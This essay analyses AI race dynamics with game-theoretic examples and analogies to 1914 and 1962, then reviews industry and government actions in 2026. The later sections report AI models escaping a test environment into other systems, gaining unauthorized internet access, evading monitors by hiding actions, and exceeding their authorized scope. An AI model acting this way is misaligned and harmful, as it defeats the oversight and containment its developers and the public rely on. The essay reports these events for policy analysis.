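The argument depends partly on the value of winning. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, falling behind would harm the United States or China but not threaten its survival, just as the United States could have survived a smaller nuclear lead in 1962. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a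 government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears an advantage that does not exist.

A government can also try to make losing less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled military threats, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the two-player example where racing alone is worth 2, raising the payoff for being cautious alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability of rival caution needed to make caution the better choice from one half to one third.

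Verification was easier in 1962 than it is with AI, because the United States could watch from the air as Soviet ships carried the missiles home. AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this gap lasts, the harder it is to sustain slower development, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Their result supports Ferguson's concern about concealment, but it is also a reason to require companies to disclose their internal capabilities earlier.

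Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, agree that inspecting AI would expose too many military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware. This could help control weapons, but it would do less about the race to AGI, since a civilian system could be as valuable to the winner as a military one.

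Speed is a separate problem, as it was for Bethmann Hollweg in late July 1914. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that military AI will shorten the time for decisions, making errors more likely and leaving less chance to use a hotline. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, as expecting the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and were "operating at machine speed". If other governments think the same way, none may want to adopt such weapons first, but a false report that one had done so could persuade the rest to follow.

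The pace of development may have a different effect from the pace of military decisions. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments don't know how far their rivals have got, and that faster, more open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which a company or government in a close race has strong reasons to avoid.

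### Plans that leave room to stop

An organizational reading of the crises is a reason to examine what AI developers have prepared to do and whether their plans let them wait. Kennedy's blockade gave him that option, while the German war plan left no room for delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term capability restraint for the ability to stop or steer AI development. In the model they adopt from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, development is safe as long as a developer's systems stay within the range it knows how to handle. Tests may show that the next system will fall outside that range, but the warning is of little use if the developer can't stop. A company would therefore need to decide in advance which test results halt a training run, who can order the halt, and what its staff and computers will do during it.

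Stopping may be expensive for a company that has borrowed money and promised customers a new model by a certain date, but it is still easier than turning around a million soldiers. Companies did pause some of their work in 2026, but a pause may not remove the danger. Soviet ships that turned back in October 1962 brought no more weapons to Cuba, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a system already ahead of safety remains dangerous until safety catches up.

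Organizations could also make enforcement dangerous. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project, or to bomb it as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a government might attack a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training a forbidden system there. They add that there may always be someone who doesn't get the word, which was Kennedy's complaint about the stray U-2 in 1962.

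### Judgment and trust

Leaders can do little if the payoff for racing alone is 4. If it is 2, a leader who raises a rival's confidence that the leader's side will be cautious from 40% to 60% could turn a race into mutual caution. The view that leaders' choices prevented war in 1962 suggests that judgment and communication matter most when neither side wants the worst outcome but each doubts the other.

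Promising caution may not convince a rival, since a developer that plans to race also gains by promising it, much as Sazonov hoped to gain by denying Russia's preparations in 1914. A promise not to train a larger model is also harder to check than the American promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which Khrushchev could expect to verify. A leader who wants a rival to believe such a promise may therefore have to admit outside inspectors or make some other visible sacrifice.

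Leaders also have to judge the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. By the post's formula, someone who accepts that estimate and thinks disaster is more than nine times as bad as victory is good should prefer mutual caution to racing alone. But we can't infer how much someone wants to win from their public estimate of the risk.

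Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in it, researchers moved freely between countries, and many advanced models were open for anyone to use. These facts are better evidence about governments than about companies. They concluded that talk of an unavoidable race could persuade rivals to start one. In the example, if enough people say that a race is inescapable, each developer's confidence in the other may fall below one half, and then both will race. The fatalism that Mombauer found among the governments of 1914 may have had a similar effect.

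### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments made the decisions in both crises, but the AI race also involves companies. Unlike the states in Waltz's theory, companies have a government above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that regulation and legal liability can change the incentives of every firm in a country at once, and that no comparable authority exists between countries. The argument that the race cannot be escaped is therefore weaker for two American companies than for the United States and China. But a government that believes it is racing another country may be reluctant to restrain its own companies.

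More players also make trust harder. If a single racing rival is enough to make caution a mistake, a developer with one rival needs to be more than 50% confident that it won't race. With five independent rivals, the developer needs to be about 87% confident in each, because 0.87⁵ is roughly one half. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding countries to their model would make a pause rational in fewer situations.

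People also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear war in 1962, when everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks the same way. But if one country thinks the shared cost is 4 and the other thinks it is 1, the less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does, and the more worried one will accelerate too once it realizes this.

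The most important difference between the Cuban missile crisis and an AI race may be their length. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to avoid war for thirteen days, while an AI race can go on for years and outlast the leaders who began it. A longer contest leaves time to build inspection systems and learn from small accidents. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But such risks are easy to ignore when each step seems safe enough.

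In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development brings a larger reward in every round, so a player who looks at one round at a time would never see a reason to stop. Over the whole game, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 each. Two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse only if the accumulated risk is above about 13%.

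In October 1962 the danger was obvious enough to take over the president's schedule. A company that releases a new model every few months may never face a moment when the danger is that clear. Even if its leaders judge each release well, a small remaining risk in each one can make disaster likely over many releases, as it can over a series of crises. Better judgment can reduce that risk, but if a rival takes larger risks, the careful company is exposed to them too.

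## What AI companies and governments did under race pressure

In 2026 AI developers repeatedly had to choose between slowing down and pushing ahead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, halted part of their training, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the dangers. But Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause, and the American government continued to treat AI as a contest to win.

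### Pressure to keep going

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules by which it manages the dangers of more capable models. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the year's clearest evidence of race pressure, because the exception depends on how close competitors are, not on how dangerous Anthropic's models are. If every developer followed the same rule, none in a close race would have to pause, even if its safeguards were inadequate.

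President Donald Trump's statements added to the pressure. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he thought the two countries could still set up safeguards together. He also called for care, but the Chinese government would have little reason to expect American restraint after hearing these statements. American companies could likewise expect no federal rule to slow their competitors soon.

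His administration also tried to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A larger lead could give American developers time to be careful, but only if they used it for that.

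### The pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

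Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, after incidents of its own. It described the measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products |
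| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Eleven days | Releases of other models |
| OpenAI, autumn | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not yet released in early November | Releases of cheaper GPT-6.1 models |

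Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pause covered only some aspects of training. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, the company had restarted the largest run and concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It began releasing Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. Evidence of danger therefore changed how OpenAI released the model but delayed it only briefly.

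The September pause was broader. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and ended the eleven-day pause on 1 October. As with Kennedy's six days of deliberation, the time was valuable because of how people used it, since a pause without the tests would have left those faults in place.

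OpenAI kept selling new models during the pause. Its release list dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September. The company advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. The pause delayed future models but didn't stop OpenAI from supplying products to customers, so it was much easier to accept than a ban on releases would have been.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly ready to sell. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, since OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for businesses, so OpenAI might have made the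 same decision for commercial reasons.

Some of the burdens lasted longer than the pauses. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17% less for the models' own work (1 − 1/1.2). Under another new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within thirty minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The German war plan had no stopping point of this kind, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether staff will follow the rule when a launch is due.

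Most of what the public knows about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had more access than most outsiders. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

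### Pledges between rivals

The two companies paused in the same summer, but each was responding to its own incidents rather than to the other's pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. Employees of AI companies added to the pressure with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but it could not bind their employers.

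On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

That exchange is the best example of reciprocity between companies in 2026, because it happened within days and did not require government action. Admitting evaluators was also the easiest of the three steps to match, since it requires a company to give up some secrecy and staff time but not to train more slowly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said a greater focus on safety would be worth the cost to maintain confidence in American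 companies. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also said pacing did not mean stopping.

Anthropic's February revision is compatible with Amodei's essay, because a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down together. Slowing down together requires trust, and embedded evaluators could help with that, since a rival has more reason to believe an outsider's report than a company's own. The evaluators would need access to unreleased models and permission to publish what they found. Even then, evaluators at two companies could not report on what a third was doing.

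Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. More companies signed it than signed the pledge on evaluators. But no court can enforce it, and a company could adopt all three measures and still develop AI as fast as it liked. An auditor could check whether the company followed its own controls, but this is useful only if the controls are strict.

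OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, went further than the accord. It called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. The company complained that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which suggests it did not think its rivals had matched the pause.

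OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay published eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A shared measure would make it easier to see who is approaching a threshold. But perplexity depends on which text the model predicts, and a company could leave its most capable system out of the test. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to publish its own progress on the measure even though this is competitively sensitive. Publishing it would be a small sacrifice that a rival could observe, provided someone outside the company can repeat the measurement.

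OpenAI also promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asked other developers to promise the same. The promise is broad, but it has not yet required the company to sacrifice anything. OpenAI still believes it must build smarter AI, and it has not said which test result would make it stop for good.

### The exchange due by November

In May, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported plans for a formal dialogue between the two countries. Their negotiating teams discussed AI again in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In the official texts quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the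 next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

Trump and Xi raised the subject on time, but there is no public evidence that officials had begun the more detailed exchange, comparing tests or safety methods, by early December. Bessent had said on 10 November that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. They met there for about an hour on 19 November, and Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The published accounts of the summit describe no separate session for officials to compare their methods.

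The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Yet the two presidents could evidently put a shared danger in writing when they wanted to, since in Shenzhen they joined Russia in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

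An unwritten promise can work if the other side can verify it, as Khrushchev could with the Jupiter missiles. A promise about human control is much harder to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is still formally in charge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in a VOA interview that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He added that China's army wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents.

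The incident channel could be more useful than its modest terms suggest, because a government may mistake a rival's accident for something its leaders ordered, much as Kennedy's advisers misread the loss of the U-2 over Cuba. A government whose AI agents had broken into foreign computers could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. The other side would still have to believe the explanation, and a government might be tempted to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. On 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, but he did not say that it was working.

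Neither government committed to slowing AI development in these agreements. Officials can talk about testing and report accidents while their companies compete as hard as before, and Bessent said the rule on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. The diplomacy is much stronger evidence that rivals can cooperate against accidents and misunderstandings than that they can agree to slow down.

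### Changed incentives or a change of mind

A structural explanation can account for most of the companies' restraint. A developer that cannot contain its own models has reason to repair its defences whatever its rivals do, because another escape could expose it to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. By August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) was reporting increased scrutiny of the leading laboratories. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, so it may have given up less than usual by idling some of its research machines.

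The timing mostly fits this reading. OpenAI's training pauses came after incidents and ended once it had made repairs. Two companies under different chief executives also reacted similarly, as we would expect if their situation mattered more than their leaders.

The evidence for choice is weaker. OpenAI could have continued training while it tried to repair its systems, and it kept its largest run on hold partly because of what GPT-6.1 Astra might be able to do in future. OpenAI's refusal to release Astra also depended on somebody's judgment of the test results. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know who inside the companies argued against these decisions and why they lost. The recordings of Kennedy's advisers provide that kind of evidence for 1962, but no comparable record of the companies' discussions is public.

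On either reading, the strongest version of the race argument is wrong, because developers did stop some of their most important work while their rivals were free to continue. It is wrong even if the pauses have a structural explanation. If an incident can make caution worthwhile, legal liability, insurance or strict customers could too, and governments can influence all three without waiting for another incident.

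The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a company would give up its lead. Suppose a company that accepts only pauses that sacrifice little had a 90% chance of acting as OpenAI did in September, and a company willing to fall behind had a 95% chance. Seeing the pause would then raise the odds that the company is willing to fall behind by only about 6%.

A developer also loses more of its lead the longer and more often it pauses. If it is three months ahead and its rival does not slow down, an eleven-day halt uses up about 12% of the lead. Eight such halts would use up nearly all of it, and a six-month halt would leave the developer three months behind. None of the training pauses of 2026 came close to six months, and Anthropic's February policy no longer commits it to stopping when a competitor is that close behind.
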